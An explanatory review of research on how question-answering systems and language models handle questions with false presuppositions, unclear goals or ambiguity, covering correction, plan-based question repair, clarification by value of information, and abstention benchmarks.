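CO-OP had an advantage that a search engine lacks, because if a university's records list no linguistics courses for a term, there almost certainly were none. But general reference works rarely say that something doesn't exist. An encyclopedia article on the company Mars, for example, is unlikely to mention that it has no stock symbol.

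Kim and colleagues revived Kaplan's approach for general-knowledge questions. Question-answering programs at the time either labelled a query "unanswerable" without giving a reason or gave an answer of the expected type. In January 2021, for example, Google answered "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" with Thomas Edison, and Bing answered "When did Marie Curie discover Uranium?" with 1896. Kim and colleagues objected that answering such questions with any name or year endorses the false presupposition.

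Two of the researchers examined 100 unanswerable questions that began with words such as "who" or "when". The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches that Google researchers had paired with Wikipedia pages. Both attributed 30 of the 100 to a failed presupposition. The presupposition came from the question word in 19 of these, from "the" in ten and from a factive verb in one. Questions that begin with such words make up about 69 per cent of the collection, so Kim and colleagues estimated that failed presuppositions explain about 21 per cent of its unanswerable questions.

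The 21 per cent figure covers only questions that annotators had already found unanswerable, so it is not the share of all searches that rest on a falsehood. The researchers counted a presupposition as failed if the single Wikipedia page paired with the question did not support it, so some of the 30 may have been true. The two annotators agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.586, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

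### Generate, verify, explain

Kim and colleagues proposed a pipeline with three steps, and tested how well a program could carry out each one.

In the first step, a program generates a question's presuppositions by analysing its grammar, finding the triggers and filling in a template for each. It turns "which philosopher advocated the idea of return to nature" into "some philosopher advocated the idea of return to nature". One of the researchers checked 162 of these outputs and judged 134, or 83 per cent, to be real presuppositions. Most of the rest were ungrammatical, and ten were claims that the question did not presuppose. For instance, the template for possessives turned "Bachelor's degree" into the claim that a bachelor has a degree.

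The second step checks each presupposition against the Wikipedia page. The researchers mainly used language models trained to detect whether one sentence follows from another, and treated a presupposition as verified if at least one sentence on the page supported it. This was the weakest step. The best version labelled 79 per cent of presuppositions correctly, while always choosing the more common label would have scored 78 per cent. On a measure that gives both labels equal weight, the best version scored 0.60 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for always choosing the more common label.

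The third step is to explain the failure by placing the standard phrase "This question is unanswerable because we could not verify that" before the presupposition. Kim and colleagues chose "could not verify" over "it is false that" because the program had consulted only one page. CO-OP's "I don't know of any" is similarly cautious.

The researchers also gave the presuppositions and the results of the verification step to an existing question-answering program, to see if this would help it recognise unanswerable questions. Its accuracy rose only from 69.5 to 70.3 per cent. In one case that improved, a user had asked who played David Brent's girlfriend in the television series *The Office*. The original program named Julia Davis, who voiced a different character. When it also received the presupposition that Brent has a girlfriend and the result of checking it, the program correctly treated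 the question as unanswerable.

### Which reply people preferred

Before building the pipeline, Kim and colleagues tested whether its ideal output would be worth having. They chose 100 questions that they were confident had failed presuppositions and prepared four replies to each. For a question about where to buy a Japanese dwarf flying squirrel, these were:

| Type of reply | Reply to the squirrel question |
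|---|---|
| Plain refusal | The question is unanswerable |
| Correction | The question is unanswerable because nobody could verify that the squirrel is for sale anywhere |
| Irrelevant reason | The question is unanswerable because the squirrel grows to 20 cm and can glide between trees |
| Search result | A sentence about the owner of a stolen gnome who decided not to sell it on eBay |

The irrelevant reasons came from random sentences in a related Wikipedia article and were included to check that people did not simply prefer longer replies. The search results came from a program that could draw on all of Wikipedia, and the researchers edited the results for grammar. Five raters, recruited through an internal Google platform, compared every pair of replies to each question, making six comparisons per question and 3,000 judgements in total. They preferred the correction to each of the three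 alternatives, and preferred it to the plain refusal by a wide margin.

This supports explaining a refusal, but it is weaker evidence about how to help an asker. Kim and colleagues defined "better" as what the raters preferred, and noted that other qualities, such as trustworthiness, might matter too. The raters only imagined having typed the questions, so they had no purpose of their own for a reply to serve. The researchers wrote the corrections by hand for questions they knew to be faulty, so the study shows the appeal of a perfect system rather than the one they built. None of the four replies combined a correction with something useful, such as the name of a similar animal that people can buy.

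### Assumptions that no word carries

Kim and colleagues' pipeline can find only assumptions that have a trigger. Wang and Blanco (2025), in *Identifying and Answering Questions with False Assumptions*, updated it with large language models, which can also list beliefs that the wording only suggests. One of their examples is "Why can bald people grow beards?" The presupposition that bald people can grow beards is true. The asker's mistake is to think that head hair and facial hair are the same, and no word in the question expresses that belief.

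Wang and Blanco use a model to break a question into "atomic assumptions", each a single simple claim. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, produced an average of 4.7 per question. The program then retrieves relevant sentences, mostly from Wikipedia, and a model uses them to judge each assumption. If any assumption is false, the program classifies the question as faulty and names the false assumption in its answer. For "When did the San Andreas Fault last erupt?", the program judges it true that the fault is a geological feature, but false that the fault can erupt or has erupted.

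They tested the method on three collections. *(QA)2*, by Kim, Htut and colleagues, supplied search queries, *Crepe* (2022) supplied questions from a Reddit forum, and FalseQA supplied questions that paid workers made up. The table gives the percentage of questions that a model correctly sorted into faulty and sound. The *Crepe* column instead gives F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses faulty questions or flags sound ones.

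| Model and method | *(QA)2* | *Crepe* (F1) | FalseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, question alone | 72.3 | 62.6 | 73.8 |
| GPT-4o, with retrieved sentences | 76.5 | 69.2 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4o, with retrieved sentences and listed assumptions | 73.9 | 69.9 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, question alone | 55.4 | 52.5 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3 70B, with retrieved sentences | 63.3 | 62.3 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, with retrieved sentences and listed assumptions | 65.8 | 70.1 | 85.4 |

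Retrieving sentences helped in every case. Lists of the assumptions, written by GPT-4o, helped the weaker model, Llama 3 70B, on all three collections. The lists gave GPT-4o itself a small extra gain on two collections and made it slightly worse on the search queries. Much newer models now exist, so the differences between methods are more informative than the scores.

The stronger argument for listing assumptions is that a useful correction has to name the right mistake. Wang and Blanco checked their method's verdicts on 1,006 assumptions from 300 faulty questions it had caught. Its F1 score was between 0.86 and 0.88 out of 1, depending on the collection. When they told GPT-4o only that a question contained a false assumption and asked for an explanation, it identified the right assumption for 93 per cent of the FalseQA questions but only 67 per cent of the Reddit ones.

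Verification remains a problem. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) tested such pipelines on sound questions and found that the pipelines rejected many true assumptions.

### When a correction is pedantic

Even an accurate correction can be unhelpful. Someone who asks which linguist invented the lightbulb and is told "No linguist invented the lightbulb" has learned something, but must ask again to find out who did. A better reply would say that Thomas Edison usually gets the credit, and that he was an inventor and businessman, not a linguist. Google's answer named Edison but didn't say that he wasn't a linguist, so the asker could come away thinking he was one.

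Defenders of correction can accept this, because Kaplan's rule does not require the answerer to stop after correcting the mistake. *The Architecture of a Cooperative Respondent*, a study of how to design such programs, notes that helpful replies in transcripts of natural dialogue typically do several things at once, such as identifying a misconception and describing an alternative. Gaasterland and colleagues describe a 1984 system by Kathleen McCoy that handled "Where are the gills on a whale?" this way. It inferred that the user probably thought whales were fish, and replied that whales have no gills and breathe through lungs. *PreWoMe* (2023) uses the same approach in a pipeline for language models. Its example question asks when the Great Depression began "before world war 1", and its instructions tell the model to correct the date and then answer using the corrected assumption.

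Sometimes the correction hardly matters. When asked "Which country won the most gold medals in the Olympics in 2020?", ChatGPT answered that the United States did, at the 2020 Summer Olympics in Tokyo. Wang and Blanco call this answer misleading because those Games took place in 2021, and they prefer a reply that points out the false date. But the Games kept 2020 in their official name, so the question still identifies them, just as the martini identifies Donnellan's partygoer. Someone who wants to know which country won needs the answer "the United States" and at most a passing mention of the date. For questions that wrongly presuppose a single answer, Kim and colleagues suggest that giving all the answers may be better than announcing that there is more than one. CO-OP did this with the contacts at NASA.

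As Gaasterland and colleagues describe, Kaplan also had a simple method for going beyond a correction. If one part of a query fails, the program can remove it and answer the rest. Removing "linguist" from the lightbulb question leaves "Who invented the lightbulb?", which has a familiar answer and is very probably what the asker wanted to know. The method doesn't work for the Mars query, because removing "Mars" leaves a request for the stock symbol of candy in general. To find a better replacement, the answerer would have to work out why the asker wanted the symbol.

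## The view that the answerer should work out the goal and answer a better question

Removing the faulty word from a question, as Kaplan suggested, gives a useful replacement only if the remaining words describe what the asker wants. Around the same time, researchers in Toronto and Massachusetts treated a question as evidence of what the asker was trying to do. Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1982) argued in *Beyond question answering* that users expect question-answering programs to do this, and want responses that address their unstated goals and plans.

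### Questions as steps in a plan

In artificial intelligence, a plan is a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can perform it, and effects, which hold afterwards. To board a train, a traveller must be at the right gate at the right time, so they need to know both, and they can find out by asking a clerk. In plan recognition, an observer works backwards from an action, such as a question, to infer the plan behind it.

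Perrault and Allen (1980), in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, give rules for working out a speaker's goal. One rule says that if a person seems to want to perform an action, they plausibly want its effects. With rules like this, a listener can infer from the question "When does the next train to Montreal leave?" that the asker wants to know the departure time, and from that, that they want to catch the train. These rules don't guarantee true conclusions, so Allen's program rated competing explanations by plausibility. The program simulated a clerk at a railway station, where almost everyone wants to board a train or meet one. With so few goals to consider, a clerk can understand even a fragment such as "The 3:15 train to Windsor?", an example from *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence* (Perrault, Allen and Cohen, 1978).

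An answerer who has recognised the asker's plan can look for obstacles to it. If someone asks where the nearest service station is and the station is shut, Perrault and colleagues recommend the reply "It's closed". "Two blocks east" would be misleading on its own, and unnecessary if the answerer also says that the station is closed. Obstacles also explain why a good clerk volunteers information. A passenger who asks only for a departure time probably doesn't know the gate either, so the clerk replies "At 6:15 at Gate 7".

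The method has trouble with false beliefs because its rules of thumb favour plans that would work. Cheikes (1989), in *The Architecture of a Cooperative Respondent*, lists several that Allen used. The program lowered a plan's rating if an action's preconditions were false, if its effects already held, or if a description in the plan did not seem to refer to anything. But people with false beliefs often have such plans. In one of Cheikes' examples, someone asks for the combination to the lock on a door that is already unlocked. The answerer could truthfully give the combination, but the helpful reply is "The door is unlocked." To think of that reply, the answerer must first infer that the asker's plan includes a pointless step, unlocking the door.

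### "Which apartments are for sale?"

Carberry (1984), in *Understanding Pragmatically Ill-Formed Input*, designed a program that uses the asker's plan to repair a faulty question. The program handles questions that are grammatical and meaningful but concern a relation that does not exist in the database. Her main example is "Which apartments are for sale?", put to an estate agent's database in which single apartments are only for rent, while apartment buildings, condominiums, townhouses and houses are for sale.

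The program uses the earlier conversation to build a tree of the asker's goals and the actions that might achieve them. It also tracks the branch the asker is currently concerned with, called the focused plan. When a question fails, the program searches the tree for something that could replace the question's faulty part.

If the earlier conversation shows that the asker wants temporary housing, the tree includes renting an apartment, which requires an apartment for rent, so the program replaces "for sale" with "for rent". If the asker represents an investment trust that wants to expand its holdings, the tree includes buying an apartment building, which normally requires a building for sale, so the program keeps "for sale" and replaces "apartments" with "apartment buildings".

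A reply in the style of CO-OP, "I don't know of any apartments for sale", would be true for both askers but would give neither anything to act on. Eric Mays had proposed listing everything for sale and everything one can do with an apartment. Carberry objects that in a large database such a list would be long and mostly irrelevant. Her objection is fair in general, but in her own example only four kinds of property are for sale, and an agent could easily name them all.

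### Finding and choosing a replacement

Carberry's program has two families of rules for suggesting a revision. Simple substitution rules replace a term in the question with one from the asker's plan. For example, a student who wants to do an independent project asks for "the classification of Dr. Smith", but in the university's records only students have classifications. The student's plan requires a supervisor whose status is full-time or part-time, and not, for instance, on sabbatical, so the program replaces "classification" with "status".

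Path expansion rules add a link that the question leaves out. The program can't answer "When does Mitchel meet?" as asked, because the database records meeting times for courses, seminars and committees, but not for people. If the student is thinking of taking the course CS105, that plan connects a teacher to a class and the class to a time, so the program looks up when Mitchel's CS105 class meets.

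Path expansion could easily answer the wrong question, so Carberry restricts it in two ways. First, all the links must lie on a single path through the tree. A student who asks when teaching assistants are available does not get the times of classes, even though assistants belong to classes and classes have times, because going to class and getting extra help are separate parts of the plan. Second, the new question must fit what the asker may believe. "Which bed is Dr. Brown assigned?" can become a question about the beds of Dr. Brown's patients only if the asker may know that Dr. Brown is not a patient.

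The rules often suggest several revisions, and the program uses three criteria to choose between them:

- **Relevance to the plan.** It prefers a revision that concerns the focused plan to one that concerns a more general goal, and prefers immediate steps to remote details.
- **Type of change.** The mildest change keeps the asker's own relation and adds links to it. Next comes swapping one term for a similar one, then adding links and swapping a term, and finally swapping two terms.
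- **Difference in meaning.** For added links, the program counts how many there are. For a swapped term, it measures how far up a hierarchy of categories it must go from the original term to reach a category that also contains the new one.

The program starts with revisions that the focused plan suggests and accepts the best one if it scores above a threshold. Otherwise it considers more general goals and becomes less strict about the earlier candidates. It continues until it finds an acceptable revision or has none left to try.

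Carberry built the program for a limited set of university courses, requirements and policies, and she reports no trial with users. It also relies heavily on the earlier conversation, so the tree would be almost empty for a lone search query such as the one about Mars.

### The asker's beliefs and the observer's

Pollack (1986), in *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers*, identified a deeper problem with plan recognition. Under one of Allen's rules, a person who wants something to be true may want to perform an action that requires it, but the rule doesn't specify who believes that the action requires it. If only the observer believes this, it is no guide to the asker's plan, and if the asker believes it, the observer still needs some way of knowing that. Allen's program avoided the difficulty by using one set of beliefs about actions for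 both the asker and the observer.

Pollack instead treats a plan as a state of mind. A person has a plan if they believe they can perform certain acts, believe that those acts will achieve their goal, and intend to perform them for that reason. The beliefs can be false. For example, someone says they want to talk to Kathy and asks for the hospital's phone number. The question has a true answer, but the hospital has already discharged Kathy. In the version that Cheikes quotes from Pollack's dissertation, the answerer explains that Kathy left the day before and gives her home number instead of the hospital's, which the asker presumably doesn't mind.

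To reply this way, the answerer has to work out why the asker thinks that calling the hospital will reach Kathy. The asker probably believes that calling a place puts you in touch with a person who is there, and that Kathy is at the hospital. Only the second belief needs correcting. Pollack contrasts this with someone who wants to talk to Kathy and therefore asks how to stand on their head. The goal is just as clear, but the answerer can't find any belief connecting it to the question. Pollack calls such a query incoherent and suggests that the reasonable reply is "Huh?"

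Her program, SPIRIT, had several rules for finding these explanatory beliefs. One let it attribute to the asker the program's own account of what an act achieves, along with the belief that the necessary conditions hold. Another let it attribute a simpler account with one of the conditions missing. She illustrates this with a user who wants to stop Tom from reading a mail file and asks how to set its permissions to "faculty-read only". This setting keeps out everyone outside the faculty except the system manager, who is Tom.

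| The answerer's explanation | What the answerer replies |
|---|---|
| The user does not know that Tom is the system manager | Gives the command, but says that Tom manages the system |
| The user does not know that permissions don't restrict the system manager | Gives the command, but says that permissions don't apply to the manager |
| The user knows neither fact | Gives the command and both facts |
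| The user thinks the setting exists, but it does not | Says so, and suggests moving the file to a password-protected subdirectory |

In the first three cases, a reply that said only "That won't work" would leave the user guessing which belief was wrong. In the fourth, the answerer keeps the user's goal and replaces the method, much as an answerer might suggest another sweets company to an investor who asked about Mars.

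SPIRIT was a small demonstration that could handle only a few examples, and Pollack's users made its task easier by stating their goals. SPIRIT also assumed that its beliefs were complete and correct. Pollack accepts that more general programs would have to give up this assumption. If the answerer wrongly believes that Kathy has been discharged, leaving out the hospital's number does more harm than giving it.

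### Weighing goals and beliefs together

These early programs used rules to choose between explanations, but an observer can also use probabilities. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, describe how people infer the goals and beliefs behind an action as a form of Bayesian inference, the standard method of updating probabilities in the light of evidence. Applied to a question, the rule is:

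P(goal, belief | question) ∝ P(question | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)

The last term, the prior, is the probability the observer assigns to an asker having this goal and belief before hearing the question. The term before it, the likelihood, is the probability that an asker with that goal and belief would ask this question in these words. The observer multiplies the two for each combination of goal and belief, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. The symbol ∝, "is proportional to", stands for the rescaling.

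To put invented numbers on the apartment question, suppose every asker wrongly believes that single apartments are sometimes for sale, and wants either to rent or to invest. A renter would seldom ask about a sale, so the probability that a renter would use this wording is 0.05. An investor wants to buy something, so the probability for an investor is 0.30. The observer starts by treating the two goals as equally likely, then considers an asker who has been talking about temporary housing.

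| | Renter | Investor |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this wording | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Prior, no earlier conversation | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Prior × probability of wording | 0.025 | 0.150 |
| **Result** | **14%** | **86%** |
| Prior after talk of temporary housing | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Prior × probability of wording | 0.0475 | 0.0150 |
| **Result** | **76%** | **24%** |

The wording alone favours the investor by six to one, but the talk of temporary housing favours the renter by 19 to 1, which outweighs it. With these numbers, renting is the better guess only when its prior is above about 86 per cent. This suggests why Carberry's program relies so much on earlier conversation. Without that conversation, an answerer would tend to keep the words "for sale" and show apartment buildings to someone who wants to rent.

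Now suppose the observer assumes, as Allen's program did, that the asker's beliefs about such matters match its own. Someone who knew that single apartments are never for sale would have no reason to ask which ones are, so the probability of the question is 0 for both the renter and the investor. Multiplying by the priors gives 0 in both cases, whatever the priors are. No rescaling can make the two products add up to 1, so the observer cannot explain the question.

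The observer could allow for slips of the tongue by assuming that anyone might ask the question by accident, with a probability of 0.001, for example. If renters and investors are equally likely to slip, the posterior probabilities are the same as the priors, so the observer learns nothing about the goal from the question. A question that rests on a mistake is informative only to an observer who considers that the asker may be mistaken.

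Researchers studying how machines can learn what people want have made the same point about actions. If someone walks across town to a café that closed last week, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed will badly misjudge what they wanted. In 2016 Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built algorithms that infer a person's preferences from their choices while allowing for false beliefs and inconsistent planning. They also showed the same choices to people, who explained some of them as mistakes.

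In 2018 Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine applied the idea to people using controls they misunderstood. Their method estimated how a user thought the controls worked, then substituted the action that would have the effect the user expected. They tested it in simulation and with 12 participants. This resembles answering a repaired question, since the literal command is replaced with one that serves the user's purpose. But the method relies on many actions by the same person, whereas an answerer often has only one question to work from.

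### How people choose what to add

People adapt their answers to a likely goal even when nobody has made a mistake. Polina Tsvilodub, Michael Franke, Robert Hawkins and Noah Goodman studied this in 2023 with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a café has iced tea. When the café has none, a helpful waiter mentions iced coffee rather than Chardonnay, because the customer probably wants a similar cold drink. They found that people chose what to add based on what the asker probably wanted and on the context. Most of the language models they tested added irrelevant information. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, matched the human pattern only when its instructions included a worked example and an explanation.

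In real exchanges, a good answerer may not answer the literal question. Cheikes and Webber (1989), in *Elements of a Computational Model of Cooperative Response Generation*, examined emails between computer users and consultants at the University of California, Berkeley. One user asked whether there was a network link to a certain machine, and mentioned wanting to send mail there. The consultant implied that there was by explaining how to address the mail, but never said "yes".

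Cheikes and Webber propose that a program should list the things it could say, rate them, and choose among them. It might drop a direct answer because another part of the reply implies it, or because correcting a misconception matters more. The program should then check whether its draft leaves the asker stuck or needs explaining. In their example, a printer has broken down and someone asks for Ira's office phone number. Ira is out, so the number would be no use. The program says so, gives Dawn's extension instead, and explains that she may be able to fix the printer or can page Ira.

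Without the correction in that reply, the asker might wonder why they were given Dawn's number, which they need to get the printer fixed.

### Can language models repair a question?

*I Could've Asked That* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models can repair questions. The model reads a document and a question, decides whether the document can answer the question and, if it can't, writes a related question that the document does answer. In one example, a user reads about Antonin Scalia's appointment to the US Supreme Court and asks why he decided to retire, but the document says that another judge, Warren Burger, was retiring. The ideal reply explains that the document doesn't mention Scalia deciding to retire, suggests a question the document can answer, and asks whether the user would like the answer.

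The researchers first had a person repair 100 questions by hand, and identified four strategies:

| Strategy | Questions out of 100 | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct an assumption that the document contradicts | 17 | "What other foods are adulterated with turmeric?" | "What other substances are commonly adulterated in turmeric?" |
| Ask about something less specific | 20 | "How many children does Jennifer Lawrence have?" | "Is Jennifer Lawrence expecting her first child?" |
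| Find the nearest question the document answers | 44 | "How many arms does Krishna have?" | "How is Krishna typically depicted in terms of arms?" |
| Ask about something more specific | 19 | "How many children did Toni Morrison have?" | "How many children did Toni Morrison have with Harold Morrison before their divorce?" |

Only the 17 questions in the first row contradicted the document. The other 83 assumed something that the document didn't confirm but that may well have been true. So the test covers more than false assumptions, and what counts as a good repair depends on what one document contains.

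Zhao and colleagues then combined six collections of questions into a benchmark called CouldAsk. A model succeeded on an unanswerable question if it recognised the problem and wrote a new question that was relevant to the original and that the document could answer. To count as relevant, more than half of the named things, or entities, in the two questions had to overlap. A 2023 version of GPT-4 did best, with an average success rate of 26 per cent. The best results for four smaller or older models ranged from 7 to 15 per cent. GPT-4's success rate ranged from 9 per cent on questions about Reddit posts to 53 per cent on questions about BBC news articles.

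The researchers looked at 100 failed attempts from the five models. In 62, the model just repeated or rephrased the original question. In 17, the new question was irrelevant. For instance, a question about the most famous song by the band Snow Patrol became one about musicians who admire the band. Models also generally did worse when the whole question needed rewriting than when only one phrase needed changing. A question about when USB-C was developed, for example, is easy to fix because only "USB-C" has to change, to "USB".

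These models are all old now, so their scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do. The way of measuring relevance matters more. On 200 pairs of repaired questions, the overlap measure agreed almost perfectly with one person's judgement of which question was closer to the original. But it measures whether the topic has stayed the same, which is not always what the asker needs. "Which makers of sweets can I buy shares in?" may be the best repair of the Mars query for an investor, but it would probably count as irrelevant because it doesn't mention Mars. Measuring shared entities also can't show whether the person asking about apartments wants to rent or invest. Taking that into account would require scoring each reply by how well it serves a known goal.

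### When the guess is wrong

An answerer who acts on the most likely goal will sometimes be wrong. With the invented numbers, 24 of every 100 people who ask about apartments for sale after discussing temporary housing are investors, and an answerer who always assumes that they want to rent will give those 24 the wrong list. Perrault and Allen describe a shop assistant who hears "Where are the steaks?" and replies "How many do you want?" This helps a customer who wants to be served, but one who wanted to look through the steaks alone still doesn't know where they are.

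The risk is greater when the answerer replaces the question without saying so. Suppose someone asks "Which apartments are for sale?" and the answerer decides that they want to rent, looks up the rentals and replies "4B and 7C". The asker will wrongly conclude that 4B and 7C are for sale. Even if the replacement question is sound, the reply still has to make sense as an answer to the original. Like an invented stock symbol, this reply confirms the false belief. Carberry explains how her program chooses a revised question but does not discuss whether it should tell the user about the change.

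Some silent repairs are harmless. If a student asks for Dr. Smith's "classification" and learns that he is full-time faculty, the answer makes the substitution clear. Zhao and colleagues also cite a large industrial experiment from 2023, by Pedro Faustini and others, in which rewriting questions that a voice assistant could not answer improved the experience of millions of users. But that work dealt with hesitations, bad grammar and awkward phrasing. Correcting these does not change a question's meaning the way replacing "for sale" with "for rent" does.

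Two AI developers' rules ask models to consider a user's goals, but also limit what they may do without telling the user. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks it to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to consider underlying goals. It also tells Claude not to create false impressions, even with technically true statements. OpenAI's Model Spec asks its models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and to raise concerns when a request seems to conflict with the user's broader goals. It also tells them not to mislead users by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. Under either set of rules, a model may offer rentals to someone who asked about sales, but it should make clear that they are rentals.

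A wrong guess about the goal also does less harm if the answerer points out the false belief. The answerer could reply, "Single apartments here are only for rent, and these are available. If you want to buy, there are apartment buildings for sale." The renter gets the list, the investor learns to ask about buildings, and both learn that single apartments are not for sale.

That reply is short because there are only two likely goals. The Mars query has more, and the best reply for one asker may be useless or even harmful to another. For example, if the answerer gives the stock symbol of another confectionery company to help investors, someone else could enter it in the Mars row of a spreadsheet, especially if the answerer forgot to say that it belongs to a different firm.

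## The view that the answerer should ask what is meant

An answerer who can't tell whether the Mars query comes from an investor or from someone filling in a spreadsheet could ask. The asker knows their own goal, so the answerer no longer has to infer it from a few words. But asking takes another turn, and it works only if the asker can reply usefully. It works best when the problem with a question is that it has several good answers, rather than none.

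### No answer and too many answers

"The" presupposes that exactly one thing fits the description. "What is the stock symbol for Mars candy?" fails on existence because nothing fits. "What is the capital of Georgia?" fails on uniqueness because Tbilisi is the capital of the country and Atlanta is the capital of the US state. "When did" usually presupposes that something happened, and that it happened at one time. "When did Marie Curie discover uranium?" fails on the first count because she never did. "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?" fails on the second because it premiered on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November.

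Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, define a question as answerable only if the context supports exactly one answer. This definition covers both faults, since for someone who knows the facts, the Georgia question has two supported answers and the Mars question has none.

The remedies differ because clarification lets the asker choose between two answers but can't supply one when none exists. Asking "Do you mean the country or the US state?" settles the Georgia question. Replying that Georgia has no single capital would be pedantic, since the asker probably has one Georgia in mind and believes nothing false about it. The Mars query needs a correction, because no clarification from the asker will produce a stock symbol.

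A question can have several answers without being ambiguous. "Where is the Colosseum?" can be answered with Rome, Italy or Europe, and all three are true. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) therefore call a question ambiguous only if some of its valid answers cannot all be true under a single interpretation. By this test, the answerer doesn't need to ask whether someone wants the Colosseum's city, country or continent, or which of several good ways to tidy a desk they want.

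### How many searches are ambiguous

*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) was the first large attempt to count ambiguous questions. The researchers took 14,042 questions from Natural Questions, the collection of Google searches that Kim and colleagues later used. They gave paid online workers a search box limited to English Wikipedia and asked them to find every plausible answer. When a question had more than one, the workers also rewrote it for each answer, changing as little as possible. One rewritten question was "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out in cinemas?" For the questions reserved for development and testing, two people searched separately and a third checked their work.

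About 51 per cent of the development questions and 56 per cent of the test questions had several answers. The share was 47 per cent in the training set, where only one person searched for answers to each question and probably missed some. In a sample of 100 questions, the most common source of ambiguity was an event that could be understood in more than one way (39 per cent). For example, two characters in *Grey's Anatomy* marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7. Names that fit more than one person or thing accounted for 23 per cent. Two American football players, for example, are called Clay Matthews.

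These figures depend on what counts as a separate answer. Lee and colleagues relabelled some of the questions under their stricter definition and found that 206 questions earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous were not. One question was where the oldest bristlecone pine is, and the answers counted as different were a mountain, a state and a country that all describe the same place.

Many of the ambiguities in *AmbigQA* become visible only after some research. An answerer who does not know that the film had a separate premiere has no reason to ask which date the user wants.

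Min and colleagues thought a program should answer every reading of a question, which they called a "complete and immediate solution", instead of prolonging the search by asking questions. Later researchers reused their data. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) pairs each of 5,653 of the ambiguous questions with a clarifying question. *CondAmbigQA* (2025) lists the conditions under which each answer is right for 2,000 questions. Lee and colleagues' own collection, QUIREQA, has 4,703 questions and also includes unfinished queries such as "what is the".

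### When asking pays

Whether to list the answers or ask depends on what each costs the asker. Decision theorists worked out the general rule in the 1950s and 1960s, and *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) credits Paek and Horvitz with applying it to conversation in 2000. The rule is to ask if the expected gain from the reply exceeds the cost of the extra turn. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the gain from a question q as:

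VoI(q) = Σ p(y) × V(b_y) − V(b)

Here b stands for the answerer's present beliefs about what the asker means, and V(b) is the expected score of the best reply available now. Each y is a possible response from the asker, p(y) is its probability, and b_y stands for the answerer's beliefs after hearing it. The answerer should ask if VoI(q) is greater than the penalty for asking.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the answerer thinks there is a 0.6 chance the asker means the country of Georgia and a 0.4 chance they mean the state. A reply scores 1 if it contains the right capital and 0 if it doesn't. We subtract 0.1 if the asker has to read a second, unwanted answer, and 0.2 if the conversation takes an extra turn.

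| Reply | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the country | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 | 0.6 |
| Answer both | 1 − 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Ask which Georgia | 1 − 0.2 | 0.8 |

The best reply available now is to answer both, so V(b) is 0.9. Asking would raise that to 1, but the gain of 0.1 is smaller than the 0.2 penalty for the extra turn. Asking is still better than guessing, because it raises the chance of a right answer by 0.4, so an answerer who compares asking only with guessing will ask too often.

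The order changes with the circumstances:

| What changes | Guess | Answer both | Ask | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Answer both |
| The country's probability rises to 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Guess |
| The answers are long, so the reading cost is 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Ask |
| The answerer must act, for instance by booking one flight | 0.6 | not possible | 0.8 | Ask |
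| The asker can put a wrong guess right for 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Guess |

So answering both interpretations is better than asking which one is meant whenever reading the extra answer burdens the asker less than another turn would. Guessing is better than either once the likelier interpretation has a probability above 0.9.

In the last row, the asker needs another turn only in the 40 per cent of cases where the guess is wrong, so the guess scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that allows for the user correcting a wrong guess. When a simulated user could object to a wrong answer, the program asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total. This relies on the user recognising a wrong answer. Someone planning a trip to Atlanta will notice that Tbilisi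 is not what they wanted, but someone given an invented stock symbol for Mars probably won't notice the error.

People's choices roughly follow the rule. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 125 participants chose replies for situations such as a customer asking a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" When the bar had eight drinks, participants were more likely to ask what the customer wanted if they had no idea whether to expect a cocktail or a soft drink order. When it had only four, the same uncertainty made them more likely to list everything. In another experiment, participants rated how likely they were to ask before carrying out a request. Their ratings rose by about 20 points out of 100 when there were two ways to carry it out instead of one, but by only 4 or 5 when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door.

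### Whether models hold back

A language model has to recognise that it shouldn't answer yet before it can ask what the user means. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 20 collections of questions, which include more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. Some have false premises, some leave the user's intention unclear, and some lack a necessary fact. For example, "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" can't be answered without the dog's weight. A model abstains if it avoids a definite answer, whether by saying that it doesn't know, pointing out the problem or asking a question.

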